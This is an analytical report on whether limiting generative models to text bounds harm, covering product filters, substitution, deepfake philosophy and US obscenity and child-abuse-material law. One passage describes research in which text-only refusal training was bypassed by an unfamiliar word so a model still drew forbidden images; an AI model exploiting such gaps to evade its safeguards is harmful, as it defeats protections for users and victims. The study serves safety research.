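# Does Restricting Output Modality Bound the Harms of Generative Models?

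## What an output restriction is and what it would mean for it to bound harm

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of data and uses them to produce new material, such as essays, realistic pictures, voices or film clips. An output restriction limits what the program may give its user. Some restrictions concern subject matter, such as a rule against instructions for making weapons. Others concern form, as when a company lets its chatbot write an explicit scene but not draw or speak it, or a legislature punishes a picture but not a written description. Restrictions on form usually rest on the idea that words do less damage than images, voices or video, so there is a limit to the harm a text-only system can do. That limit is doubtful, because a rule may well lower the harm a system does this year without putting any ceiling on it.

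### What goes in and what comes out

The technical word for form is modality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, defines modalities as the kinds of data that a model or system can receive as input and produce as output. It gives text, images, video and robotic actions as examples, and counts computer code as a kind of text. For questions of harm, it is better to treat code separately, because someone can run a short program to draw a picture or attack a computer. That gives five output modalities: text, code, still images, audio and video.

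The kinds of input a model accepts are separate from the kinds of output it produces, but the two are easy to confuse because people call a model "multimodal" for either. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for software developers, describes the company's Claude models as able to interpret images but not to create or edit them. A developer can send Claude up to 600 images in one request and get text back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of one of that company's 2026 models, lists text as both input and output, images as input only, and no audio or video. By contrast, the model in Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* takes text, images, audio and video and returns video with sound.

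Restricting output does not prevent harms that depend on input. A model that reads photographs and writes only text could still tell a stalker the name of a stranger in a snapshot. Claude's inability to make pictures does not prevent this harm. Anthropic addresses it with a rule against naming people in images, and Claude refuses requests to do so.

### Where a restriction can sit

A model is distinct from the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. A restriction on the form of output can be built into the model, set in the product, applied by a filter, or imposed by law. These restrictions differ mainly in who can undo them and how much work that takes.

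Some models have no component that generates images, so no prompt can make them use one. No technical restriction is firmer than this, but such a model may still show users pictures through conversion, the turning of output in one modality into another. Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?* explains that Claude does not generate photos or illustrations but does build diagrams, charts and interactive visuals in HTML and SVG, two languages in which a text file describes what a screen should show. These are pictures, though a flow chart is very different from a convincing photograph of a real person.

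In other products, the component exists but someone has switched it off. GPT-6 Astra produces only text, but its specification includes an image-generation tool among the tools it can use, and OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that this tool passes the job to a separate image model. A business that builds on Astra can therefore offer a text-only service by leaving the tool out, or offer images by including it. A text-only model doesn't guarantee a text-only product, and only the claim about the product is useful to someone a user might harm. This kind of restriction is also easy to reverse, so it lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

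A filter judges each request or result as it passes. Bengio and colleagues describe filters that detect harmful content in a model's inputs or outputs and block it. Such a filter can be separated from the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but lacks its safety classifiers, which can decline requests, and is available only in limited release. A filter therefore leaves the model's abilities intact, and some of its judgements will be wrong.

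Many restrictions that look like rules about form depend on filters. For example, a product might make ordinary pictures for everybody but offer explicit material only as text, roughly as OpenAI planned for ChatGPT's text-only adult mode. The developer cannot remove or turn off the image component, because customers use it for ordinary pictures. A filter or the model's own training to refuse has to identify which pictures are explicit, so the restriction is only as reliable as that identification.

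A law can deter people from making, supplying or possessing some kind of output by threatening a penalty, but it doesn't mechanically prevent them from doing so. It can cover every provider in a country and anyone who runs a model at home, whereas a company's settings govern only one product. Laws can also refer to modality without forbidding any output. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. An annex to the Act, which the Commission publishes online, requires providers to document the modality and format of inputs and outputs. The Commission counts both text and audio as "language", while a text-only service separates them, so there is evidently more than one sensible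 way to divide modalities, and the right one depends on the purpose.

Most of these restrictions do not hold for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the company's filter and ignore its product settings. The remaining restrictions are the law and the model's inability to produce certain outputs, which lasts until someone adds the missing component.

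### Rules about form and rules about content

A modality restriction stops a system from producing one or more output modalities, altogether or for a given kind of content. A content restriction forbids a subject or a use, whatever form the output takes. "No images" is a modality restriction, "no sexual material about real people" is a content restriction, and "no sexual images" mixes the two.

A pure modality restriction is attractive because nobody has to judge content. If a service can't make images, its operator never has to decide whether the face in a picture belongs to a real person, or how old that person looks. But the restriction also rules out maps, logos and medical illustrations, and the service can still write any harmful text it could write before.

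People who test these systems treat the form of the output as relevant. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that produce both text and images, sorts seven tasks into an image group and a text group because the same principles apply to both but the specific risks differ. Its image taxonomy, drawn from earlier work on image safety, covers hateful pictures, forgery and manipulation, and violations of legal rights, including rights over a person's likeness. The taxonomy shows how specialists organise the problem, but it does not measure whether an image does more harm than a paragraph on the same subject.

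A content rule can also fail to transfer between text and images within a single model. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers used feet as a harmless stand-in for material that a company would forbid. They trained models that handle both text and images to refuse requests for pictures containing feet, but did the training only in text. The models refused 89 per cent of these requests and always complied with requests for safe subjects. When a request used an unfamiliar expression for feet, they refused only 24 per cent of the time and could still draw recognisable feet, so the training had changed their response to the ordinary word without removing the ability. The safeguard was deliberately naive, so the result is weak evidence of how often commercial systems fail in this way. It does show that a company cannot assume a content rule taught only in text will also govern pictures.

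### Bound, leakage and substitution

An output restriction bounds harm if it sets a limit that still holds when models improve and users try harder. Reducing harm is a weaker standard, since it only requires harm to fall under present conditions. A restriction can reduce harm without bounding it because of leakage and substitution. Leakage is the share of the restricted harm that the system still produces, either directly, such as when a filter misses something, or after users convert permitted output into the restricted form. Substitution is the movement of users from the restricted output to another modality or provider.

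An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose a service causes 100 units of harm a year: 60 from images, 10 from voice and 30 from text. The company makes it text-only. Some users who wanted images or voice use text instead, which raises the harm from text by a fifth, to 36 units. A tenth of the 70 units from images and voice leaks, which adds 7. The service now causes 43 units of harm a year, less than half the original total.

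The service no longer produces the other 63 units of harm, but some of that harm may still occur elsewhere. If half of it moves to other tools, those tools produce 31.5 units, and society bears 74.5 units in total.

| Where the harm arises (invented units) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the service | 30 | 36 |
| Images and voice from the service | 70 | 7 |
| Total from the service | 100 | 43 |
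| Harm that moved to other tools | 0 | 31.5 |
| Total for society | 100 | 74.5 |

The company can truthfully report a fall of 57 per cent and a regulator can truthfully report a fall of about 25 per cent. In general, write T for the original harm from text, R for the harm from the restricted modalities, g for the growth in text harm, ℓ for leakage and s for the share of the displaced harm that moves to other tools. Then

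$$\text{service} = T(1+g) + \ell R$$

$$\text{society} = T(1+g) + \ell R + s(1-\ell)R$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the restriction stops helping society once s passes about 90 per cent. If everybody moves to another tool, society bears 106 units of harm, which is worse than doing nothing, because the extra text harm is added to the harm that moved elsewhere. The formula also assumes that a displaced unit does the same damage elsewhere, but it might do more with a tool that has weaker safeguards, or less with a less capable one.

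The share s is closely related to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Where good substitutes are plentiful, a service's image feature adds little harm, so removing it prevents little. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, models of its general type went from under 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent within about a year. Among models posted between August 2024 and August 2025, a copy of Stable Diffusion was the second most downloaded. These figures show that alternatives are available and popular, but not how many people turn to them when a company removes a feature, or what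 those people make, so estimating s for a particular restriction requires evidence about users.

### Why neither total is a bound

Both 43 and 74.5 depend on values of g, ℓ and s that describe one year, one set of models and one population of users, and the restriction does not limit those values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better model doubles the original text harm to 60 and that better conversion raises leakage to 40 per cent. Users who switch to writing still add a fifth to the text harm, which brings it to 72, and leakage adds 28. The text-only service now causes 100 units of harm, as much as it did before the restriction and more than twice the earlier figure of 43. If half the remainder still moves elsewhere, the total harm to society is 121. The restriction might still be worth having, since an unrestricted service would presumably have become more harmful as well,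 but 43 was not an upper bound on the service's harm.

An output restriction can still bound one kind of harm from one provider. A service that can produce neither sound nor code that makes sound will not itself give anyone a cloned voice, however much the model's writing improves. But this does not by itself establish a bound on the service's total harm or on the harm that society bears.

The worst possible case needs separate treatment because total harm does not measure it. If the worst thing a system could do requires only text, removing its image and voice output does not change the worst case. Several of the gravest concerns about current AI involve harms that require only text. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.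 Those tests did not show that the models would provide such help. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyber operations. Advice to a novice can be given as text, and malicious software is written as code, which is also text.

Rare disasters can also outweigh ordinary harms. Suppose the invented service also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that causes a million units of harm through text alone. This adds 100 units of expected harm a year, as much as all the service's other harms before the company restricted it to text. The restriction removes none of this added harm.

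### The question in two parts

Whether restricting output modality can bound a harm depends first on whether the cause of the harm is tied to modality. Some harms are tied to it by definition. Bengio and colleagues define non-consensual intimate imagery as sexual photos or videos that someone makes or distributes without the subject's consent, and a deepfake as audio or visual content, so text cannot be either. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords and similar information, needs no picture. Other cases are harder, such as sexual writing about a real person, or a companion chatbot that a lonely user can either read or hear. If the harm comes from the appearance of a real event, a ban on realistic images removes most of it. If it comes from the humiliation of the person named, or from the user's attachment to the chatbot, text may cause nearly as much harm.

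Whether an output restriction bounds harm also depends on whether it will hold as models improve. Commercial and technical pressures make that harder. Longpre and colleagues found that multimodal and video generation grew 3.4-fold among the models people download, and Google presents Gemini Omni Flash as a step towards models that can "create and edit anything from any input". A company that keeps its product to text while competitors add video has a continuing reason to reconsider, and its users have a growing number of alternatives. Conversion also becomes easier as models get better at programming, because they can write better code for drawing. Even if the restriction held perfectly, the harm from permitted text could keep growing as the text became more persuasive or more expert.

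## Why a photograph, a drawing and a description might do different harm

Most people would probably expect an invented scene of a named politician taking a bribe to do the most damage as a photorealistic picture, less as a cartoon, and the least as a written description. That expectation justifies restricting the form of a model's output only if the picture does its damage through something the description lacks. Material can do harm in at least six ways: it can record a real abuse, use an identifiable person's likeness, pass as evidence that something happened, give usable instructions, sustain a relationship with the user, or change the viewer's desires or norms. Some of these depend on form much more than others, and instructions usually work better in text than in pictures.

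### Recording a real abuse

People can draw or describe a crime that never happened, but they can photograph only one that did. Kendall Walton gave the best-known philosophical account of this difference in *Transparent Pictures* (1984), where he claimed that photographs are transparent, meaning that people literally see things through them. Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the claim with Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese. On Walton's view, someone who looks at an 1865 photograph of Looty sees the dog herself across time, much as a telescope lets people see across space. An 1861 oil painting of Looty gives the viewer only a representation, which depends on what the painter perceived and chose to express.

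If Looty had had a torn ear, the photograph would have shown it even if the photographer never noticed, whereas the painting would have shown it only if the painter noticed and decided to include it. A written description is like the painting, and a sound recording is like the photograph. Walton's distinction is therefore between recordings and handmade representations, not between pictures and words.

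Many philosophers resist the idea that someone looking at a photograph of a dog that died in the nineteenth century sees the dog itself. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin reject it in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, although in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* they try to explain why photographs have a special standing as sources of knowledge. The argument about harm doesn't depend on literal seeing, only on the fact that a photograph of abuse could not exist unless somebody suffered the abuse, and that each new viewer gains access to what happened to that person. United States courts have relied on similar reasoning in cases about child abuse imagery.

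A generative model has no camera, so its output records nothing in any modality. Nobody has to suffer an assault for a model to produce a wholly invented picture or description of one. Benn therefore finds, in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, that the traditional objection to pornography, that it involves the sexual abuse of the people it depicts, does not apply to deepfakes. So the strongest reason for treating photographs differently from drawings and descriptions is not a direct reason to treat a model's pictures differently from its prose.

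Many synthetic images start from a photograph of a real person, and the face in such an image may depend on the real face much as a photograph does, even though the rest is invented. *On virtual transparency* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about virtual reality, finding that the medium is not transparent but that particular uses of it may be. A developer may also have trained the model on records of real abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing about United States law, concludes that the state may criminalise computer-generated abuse imagery if it depicts an actual, identifiable child or if the training data included actual abuse imagery. Otherwise, the First Amendment probably protects it under existing precedent. The use of abuse imagery in training is a serious objection, but restricting output modality doesn't remove it, because the objection concerns what went into the model.

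### Passing as evidence

A synthetic image can do harm by passing for a record. People may believe the fake, but Rini worries more that they will stop believing genuine recordings. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, meaning that they make it reasonably safe for people to rely on one another's word.

Recordings can correct false statements. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini gives more weight to a less direct effect. People who know that a recording might exist have a reason to speak carefully, whether or not anyone made one.

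A recording can do this only if people can trust it without taking somebody's word for it. Rini had visited the Temple of Concordia in Sicily and thought Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of it looked wrong. A photograph showed that the painting was inaccurate. Klenze had altered the perspective to improve the composition. If convincing fakes lead people to trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever supplied it, photographs lose this advantage over paintings. A future Nixon could dismiss the tape as a fake, and honest listeners would have some reason to doubt it too.

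Retouched photographs have circulated for a century without destroying people's ability to settle disputes. Rini argues that this is because people have been able to check doubtful photographs against video. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign dismissed an allegation that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and claimed that no camera had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos that showed it from different angles. The second video was strong corroboration because nobody could have faked it overnight. If Rini is right, there is a stronger case for restricting realistic video and audio than for restricting still images, and a rule that treats all non-text output alike does not reflect this difference.

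Don Fallis, another philosopher, describes the loss as one of degree. Fallis, in *Seeing is not believing*, begins with the need for sources that people can trust without much checking, and calls video the next best thing to being present. His formal argument, as Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga describe it in *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, uses Brian Skyrms's theory of signals. On that theory, a signal carries information about an event when it changes the event's probability. For a video V and an event E, the information in favour of the event is

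$$I = \log_2 \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the politician took the bribe. If he did, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video will surface, and if he didn't, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will release a convincing fake. A viewer who sees such a video should put the probability of bribery at about 85 per cent. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to 20 per cent, the viewer should put it at only about 22 per cent. The information the video provides about the bribe falls from about 3.1 bits to 1.1, even if the video is genuine and nobody is deceived. In *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019), Fallis said that once convincing fakes were cheap, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

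This makes modality somewhat important, but perhaps only for a while. Anyone has always been able to type a false accusation, so careful readers already discount an anonymous paragraph, and another one from a chatbot does them little harm. A fake video does more damage because people still trust video. As fakes multiply and viewers grow more skeptical, there is less trust for a new one to exploit or destroy. Arguments for restricting video that rest on people's trust in it therefore weaken as that trust declines.

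In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) doubts that the medium ever had this authority on its own. He compares a camera with a thermometer, which people can trust only because other people design, operate and maintain it properly. Following the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he argues that news photographs kept their credibility after digital editing became easy because professional norms forbid manipulation and colleagues punish it. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of beliefs based on video, but denies that they turn video into a different kind of evidence. He also questions whether testimony needs an independent backstop, since people may be able to check many fallible sources against one another.

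On this view, whether something is a photograph, a drawing or a text is a poor guide to how much it should be trusted. A signed article in a newspaper that corrects its errors may deserve more trust than an unsourced clip, and Habgood-Coote allows that a well-regulated practice can produce reliable hand-drawn pictures. Restrictions should therefore target passing off fakes as genuine, whatever their form. Sorell (2022) also argues, in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, that deepfake technology is not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. The deflationary reply seems strongest for news from known outlets. It is weaker for a clip that circulates among school pupils, where no editor enforces standards. To find out how far realism sways such viewers, experiments on belief are more useful than an analysis of photography.

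### Using a person's likeness

A fake can hurt someone even when everyone knows it is fake. Rini quotes a 2018 Reddit request for a fabricated sexual video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya. The requester predicted that viewers would recognise the video as fake and that Kadyrov's reputation would suffer anyway.

Benjamin Sobel's *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026) builds a legal theory on this possibility. American statutes against pornographic deepfakes use the language of fact, prohibiting "digital forgeries", "false" images, or media "indistinguishable" from authentic recordings. Yet the typical statute covers pictures that are not forgeries and that a reasonable observer can easily distinguish from recordings. Sobel concludes that these laws really target certain outrageous depictions as such. He thinks they should, because pornographic deepfakes cause harm whether or not they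 state anything false.

Sobel uses semiotics, the study of how signs convey meaning, to distinguish photographs and video recordings, which record events, from deepfakes, which only depict them. A justification for regulating records therefore doesn't automatically extend to deepfakes. Laws on subjects as different as flag burning and trademarks have banned outrageous depictions, but Sobel argues that courts have avoided the constitutional question by treating fictional depictions as factual records. Laws against deepfakes make that question harder to avoid. Courts will have to decide how far the state may forbid expression because it is outrageous, a ground that American law disfavours.

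Jacob Noti-Victor, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell in 2025, notes that most of the statutes do not let a distributor escape liability by labelling the image as fictional, which would be strange if the wrong were deception. He also points to Sobel's comparison of deepfakes with written sexual fantasies about real people, which the First Amendment generally protects. A labelled deepfake and a written fantasy can both be offensive depictions of an identifiable person, though neither is presented as a record of an event. Noti-Victor suggests that visual realism may make the deepfake harmful enough to justify different treatment. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the amount of harm, which the distinction between recording and depicting doesn't establish.

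*Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* puts more weight on belief, holding that the harm depends significantly on whether viewers could mistake deepfakes for photographs. Its disagreement with Sobel may arise partly because they consider different harms. A blackmailer who threatens to send a fake to someone's employer needs the employer to believe it, or at least to wonder whether it is real. Humiliation may not require anyone to believe it. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in a briefing on law reform, object to the word "fake" because it implies a contrast with the real, whereas the images feel very real to women who experience this abuse.

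In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) defends the line between drawings and deepfakes without appealing to harm. He starts from a case devised by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from pictures she posted online, and no one else can ever discover it. Kirkpatrick thinks the man wrongs her, even though the deepfake doesn't damage her reputation or welfare, because people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate performances. On his account, a hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a photograph because the painter interprets that person through skill and labour, whereas someone who runs the face through software simulates the person's presence, even if the result carries a watermark. Kirkpatrick admits that he has reached a stalemate with readers who see nothing wrong in Öhman's case.

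Even for readers who share Kirkpatrick's intuition, this line depends on how someone made the picture rather than on output modality, so two identical portraits could fall on opposite sides of it if a person painted one and a model generated the other. It is also unclear where an obviously unreal cartoon would fall if a model produced it from photographs of a politician. Kirkpatrick confines the right to biometric features such as the face and voice, but his analogy doesn't explain why. He compares the deepfake to a cheque that a creditor forges to collect a real debt, which wrongs the debtor because the creditor acted in the debtor's name without authority. A forged cheque is a written document, and if unauthorised authorship is the underlying wrong, a fake confession or love letter in a real person's name seems to involve it too.

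Text can also degrade a named person without imitating them. A sexual story that gives a pupil's name, school and street identifies her more precisely than her face would, and her classmates can share it as easily as a picture. A drawing can be recognisable from a scar, a hairstyle or a caption. Pictures can be more humiliating in some ways, because people understand them at a glance, whatever language they speak, and because they show the victim with a body and an expression that a reader would have to imagine. These are good reasons to expect more harm from pictures and to deal with them first, but they don't show that stories are harmless.

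### Instructions, relationships and norms

When the harm comes from instructions, the usual ranking is often reversed, and text is more dangerous than a photograph. A photograph of a finished device tells a novice little about how to build it. Text can give quantities, the order of steps and answers to follow-up questions, and a computer can run code directly. Diagrams help with layout, and a video can demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe, but a developer who restricts a model to text leaves most of its ability to instruct intact.

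A user's relationship with a system depends mainly on whether the system replies, and probably on whether it remembers the user and adapts. People formed attachments through letters long before they could telephone each other, so text should in principle be enough. Voice adds tone and timing and might deepen the attachment, as might a face on the screen, but this needs testing in trials with real users. A still image cannot reply, however realistic it is. The important distinction here is therefore between interactive and static output, which puts text chatbots in the same category as talking ones.

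Changes in desires or norms can come through any modality. According to Kirkpatrick, Öhman argues that even a private deepfake gets much of its moral significance from a wider system that reduces women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick replies that a secret deepfake would also wrong a rich and powerful man, so oppression cannot be the whole explanation. Benn adds that harm to viewers, or to people outside the picture, doesn't explain the objection of the person depicted. Neither reply rules out an effect on the audience. If the danger lies in what an audience comes to enjoy or regard as normal, novels and drawings can contribute to it too, even when their characters are fictional, though realistic pictures might have a stronger effect.

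| Way of doing harm | Realistic image, video or voice | Drawing | Text or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a real abuse | Only where it reuses a real recording | No | No |
| Uses a person's likeness | Yes | Yes, if recognisable | No likeness, but can name and degrade |
| Passes as evidence | Yes, while people trust recordings | Seldom | Yes, as a forged document or false report |
| Gives usable instructions | In part | In part, as diagrams | Yes |
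| Sustains a relationship | Interactive voice or video can | No | Interactive text can |
| Changes desires or norms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a principled line would need

A principled restriction has to be based on how an output causes harm. A ban on cloning real people's voices without their consent meets this standard, because a voice is part of a person's likeness and a false recording can pass as evidence. A general text-only rule isn't based on any single mechanism of harm. It blocks realistic likenesses and fake recordings, but it also blocks pictures of imaginary landscapes, which raise neither concern, and it leaves instructions and companionship largely unaffected.

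The developer or legislature must also be able to apply the line consistently. If a company forbids sexual pictures of real people because they degrade the person depicted, it needs a reason for allowing written scenes that degrade the same person. It could reply that pictures usually do more damage and that it has chosen to deal with the worst cases first. That is a reasonable priority if evidence supports it, but the company must then act on text too if text turns out to be nearly as damaging. Consistency also requires workable categories. To enforce a ban on "realistic" images of "identifiable" people, someone must decide how stylised a picture must be to count as a drawing, and whether a caption makes its subject identifiable.

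Finally, any restriction has to remain justified and effective as technology improves. A rule that depends on the special authority of video loses part of its justification as viewers learn to distrust video. A text-only rule becomes less effective as models write better code for drawing pictures. A rule against unauthorised realistic likenesses holds up better, at least as a principle, because the wrong it addresses does not depend on whether the fake deceives anyone or which software produced it. It still does not protect a person named in a degrading story, and a developer who permits such stories needs a reason other than the absence of a picture.

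## How United States courts separate photographs, synthetic images, drawings and text

American criminal law gives developers little reason to rely on restricting output modality. In cases about sexual material concerning children, courts have ruled on every form from photographs to plain text. Federal courts have upheld convictions for emails and stories that contained no pictures, and in August 2026 one court held that the government could not punish a man for keeping realistic, obscene, computer-generated images at home. Judges in these cases mostly ask whether a real child was involved, whether the material is obscene, and whether the defendant made it, distributed it or only kept it at home.

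The First Amendment's protection of speech covers films, pictures and books as well as spoken words, but the Supreme Court excludes a few kinds of material. It excludes obscenity because of what the material communicates, and sexual images made with real children because of how they were made. Courts used to call such images child pornography and increasingly call them child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

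### Obscenity and the home

In the 1960s police found three reels of obscene film in a Georgia man's home, and the state convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), rejecting Georgia's argument that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court said a state has no business deciding what a man reads or watches alone in his own house. An appeals court traced the later history of this right in an opinion reproduced in full in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In 1971 and 1973 the Supreme Court held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to sell it, import it or carry it across state lines, so the state may still punish whoever supplies it.

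*Miller v. California* (1973) supplied the definition of obscenity that courts still use. As Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, restates it, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

1. An average person who applied the standards of the community would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid one.
2. The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the relevant law specifically names.
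3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The words "depicts or describes" cover prose as well as pictures. The Court held the same day in *Kaplan v. California*, a case about a bookseller, that words alone can be obscene. It added that it had always scrutinized judgments against books especially closely.

Obscenity rulings are difficult to predict because jurors apply their own community's standards to a work's sexual appeal and offensiveness, though not to its value, and appeals courts then examine the material themselves.

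### Material made with real children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a man had been convicted of selling two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court threw out the conviction because the state's law covered material that was not obscene and might apply to medical textbooks. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and created a separate category of unprotected speech for sexual material made with real children. It reasoned that protecting children is an objective of "surpassing importance", that a film permanently records a child's abuse and does further harm as it circulates, and that sales give people a financial motive to abuse more children. The Court also thought that such material had almost no value and that denying it protection was consistent with earlier decisions. These reasons do not depend on whether a viewer finds a film offensive, so prosecutors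 do not have to prove obscenity.

The New York law in *Ferber* covered live plays and dances as well as films and photographs, so the case was about more than pictures. All of these forms require a child to take part.

Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court decided that the privacy of the home does not protect such material either. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's house, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court found the cases obviously different because Georgia had tried to regulate a man's thoughts, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for their exploitation. The Court also mentioned evidence that offenders use such images to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity.

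### The four arguments of 2002

In 1996 Congress extended the ban to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down that part of it in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law covered virtual CSAM, which is made without any real child, even when it was not obscene. It therefore banned material that neither *Miller* nor *Ferber* had placed outside the First Amendment's protection.

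The government had offered four justifications. It said that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, and the Court replied that the state cannot ban material fit for adults just because it might reach a child. The government also said that the images whet offenders' appetites and encourage them to commit crimes. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse, and held that a tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban.

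The government argued that virtual images were substitutes for real ones, so it had to suppress them to eliminate the trade in real images. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, virtual images would drive real ones out of the market, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children when they could make the images by computer. On this reasoning, a legal substitute might reduce harm, but only if buyers don't care whether the child is real.

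Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech. Better software has strengthened this government argument more than the other three, because this one depends on how realistic fakes are. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote at the time that the government might have a compelling reason to regulate some virtual images if technology made the laws against images of real children impossible to enforce.

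The Court treated morphed images separately. A morphed image is an innocent photograph of a real child, altered so that the child appears to take part in a sexual act. The Court observed that such images affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*, but it did not rule on the ban on them because nobody had challenged it. Higginson (2022), in *United States v. Arthur*, quotes the current federal definition of child pornography, which still includes images modified to make an "identifiable minor" appear to engage in sexual conduct. Morphed and virtual images are both synthetic, and a viewer might be unable to tell them apart, but a morphed image has a real victim who could appear in court. Congress has since legislated on sexual deepfakes of adults too, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

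### Section 1466A

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The federal definition now covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, defence lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026) quote a Senate report on the bill that explains how Congress tried to stay within the Court's ruling. Prosecutors could rely on an image's realism, but a defendant would have a complete defence if he could show that nobody had used an actual minor to make it. This moved much of the problem of proof from the government to the defendant.

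The Senate report also predicted that entirely virtual images this realistic would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future. Twenty years later, prosecutors alleged that a man had made hundreds of them on his laptop.

The Act also created section 1466A of the federal criminal code, an obscenity law under which prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor depicted exists. The section prohibits knowingly making, distributing or receiving an obscene "visual depiction of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct, or possessing one in order to distribute it. It expressly covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Section 1466A(b)(1) also prohibits simple possession of the same material.

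Another clause covers images of certain sexual acts if they appear to involve a minor and lack serious value. It omits *Miller*'s requirements of prurience and patent offensiveness, so it seems more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the rest of the section.

Section 1466A does not cover text, so prosecutors use older obscenity laws when a case involves only writing. Section 1462 forbids transporting or receiving obscene matter through interstate commerce, including over the internet, and it covers books, pamphlets and "writing" as well as pictures. The maximum sentence for a first offence is 20 years for a drawing under section 1466A and five years for a story under section 1462. Congress wrote this difference into the statutes, and the Constitution does not require it.

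### Cartoons, emails and stories

Prosecutors charged Dwight Whorley over 20 anime cartoons, 15 photographs of real children, and 20 text-only emails that described fictional sexual acts involving children. They charged him twice for each cartoon, once under section 1462 and once under section 1466A. A jury convicted him on 74 of 75 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

Whorley argued on appeal that text alone cannot be obscene. In *United States v. Whorley*, Niemeyer (2008) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, writing that the traditional definitions of obscenity "have never depended on the form or medium of expression". The court also upheld the cartoon convictions, because section 1466A(a)(1) punishes only obscene depictions, which the 2002 ruling had not protected. *Stanley* did not protect Whorley, because the charges concerned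 material he had sent or received through channels of commerce.

Judge Gregory dissented on the emails. He called them pure speech between consenting adults and said that producing them had harmed no child and supported no market in abuse. In his view, the government's only remaining justification was the fear that fantasies encourage crime, which the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. He also worried that a novelist might be prosecuted for emailing the relevant chapters of a book like *Lolita* to a willing reader.

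Gregory treated cartoons differently. He agreed that a drawing of an invented child can be obscene and would have upheld the section 1462 convictions for the cartoons, although he read section 1466A(a)(1) as requiring an actual child. His position is awkward because his points about the emails, that nobody abused a child to make them and that they fed no market for abuse, seem to apply equally to cartoons. Judge Jones, who joined the majority, admitted to "some disquiet" about the email convictions but noted that Whorley had never disputed that the emails met the *Miller* test. The decision therefore establishes that text can be obscene but gives little guidance on how much text is.

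Thomas Arthur's case involved far more text. From the 1990s until 2019 he ran a website that grew to more than 25,000 erotic stories, many about the abuse of children, by several thousand authors. Readers had to subscribe for full access. Prosecutors brought three counts over drawings that authors had used as profile pictures, five over stories by other people, and one for running a business that sold obscene matter. They based the last count partly on two stories that Arthur had written. The jury convicted him on all nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years. On appeal, both sides agreed that none of the charged material was child pornography as federal law defines it.

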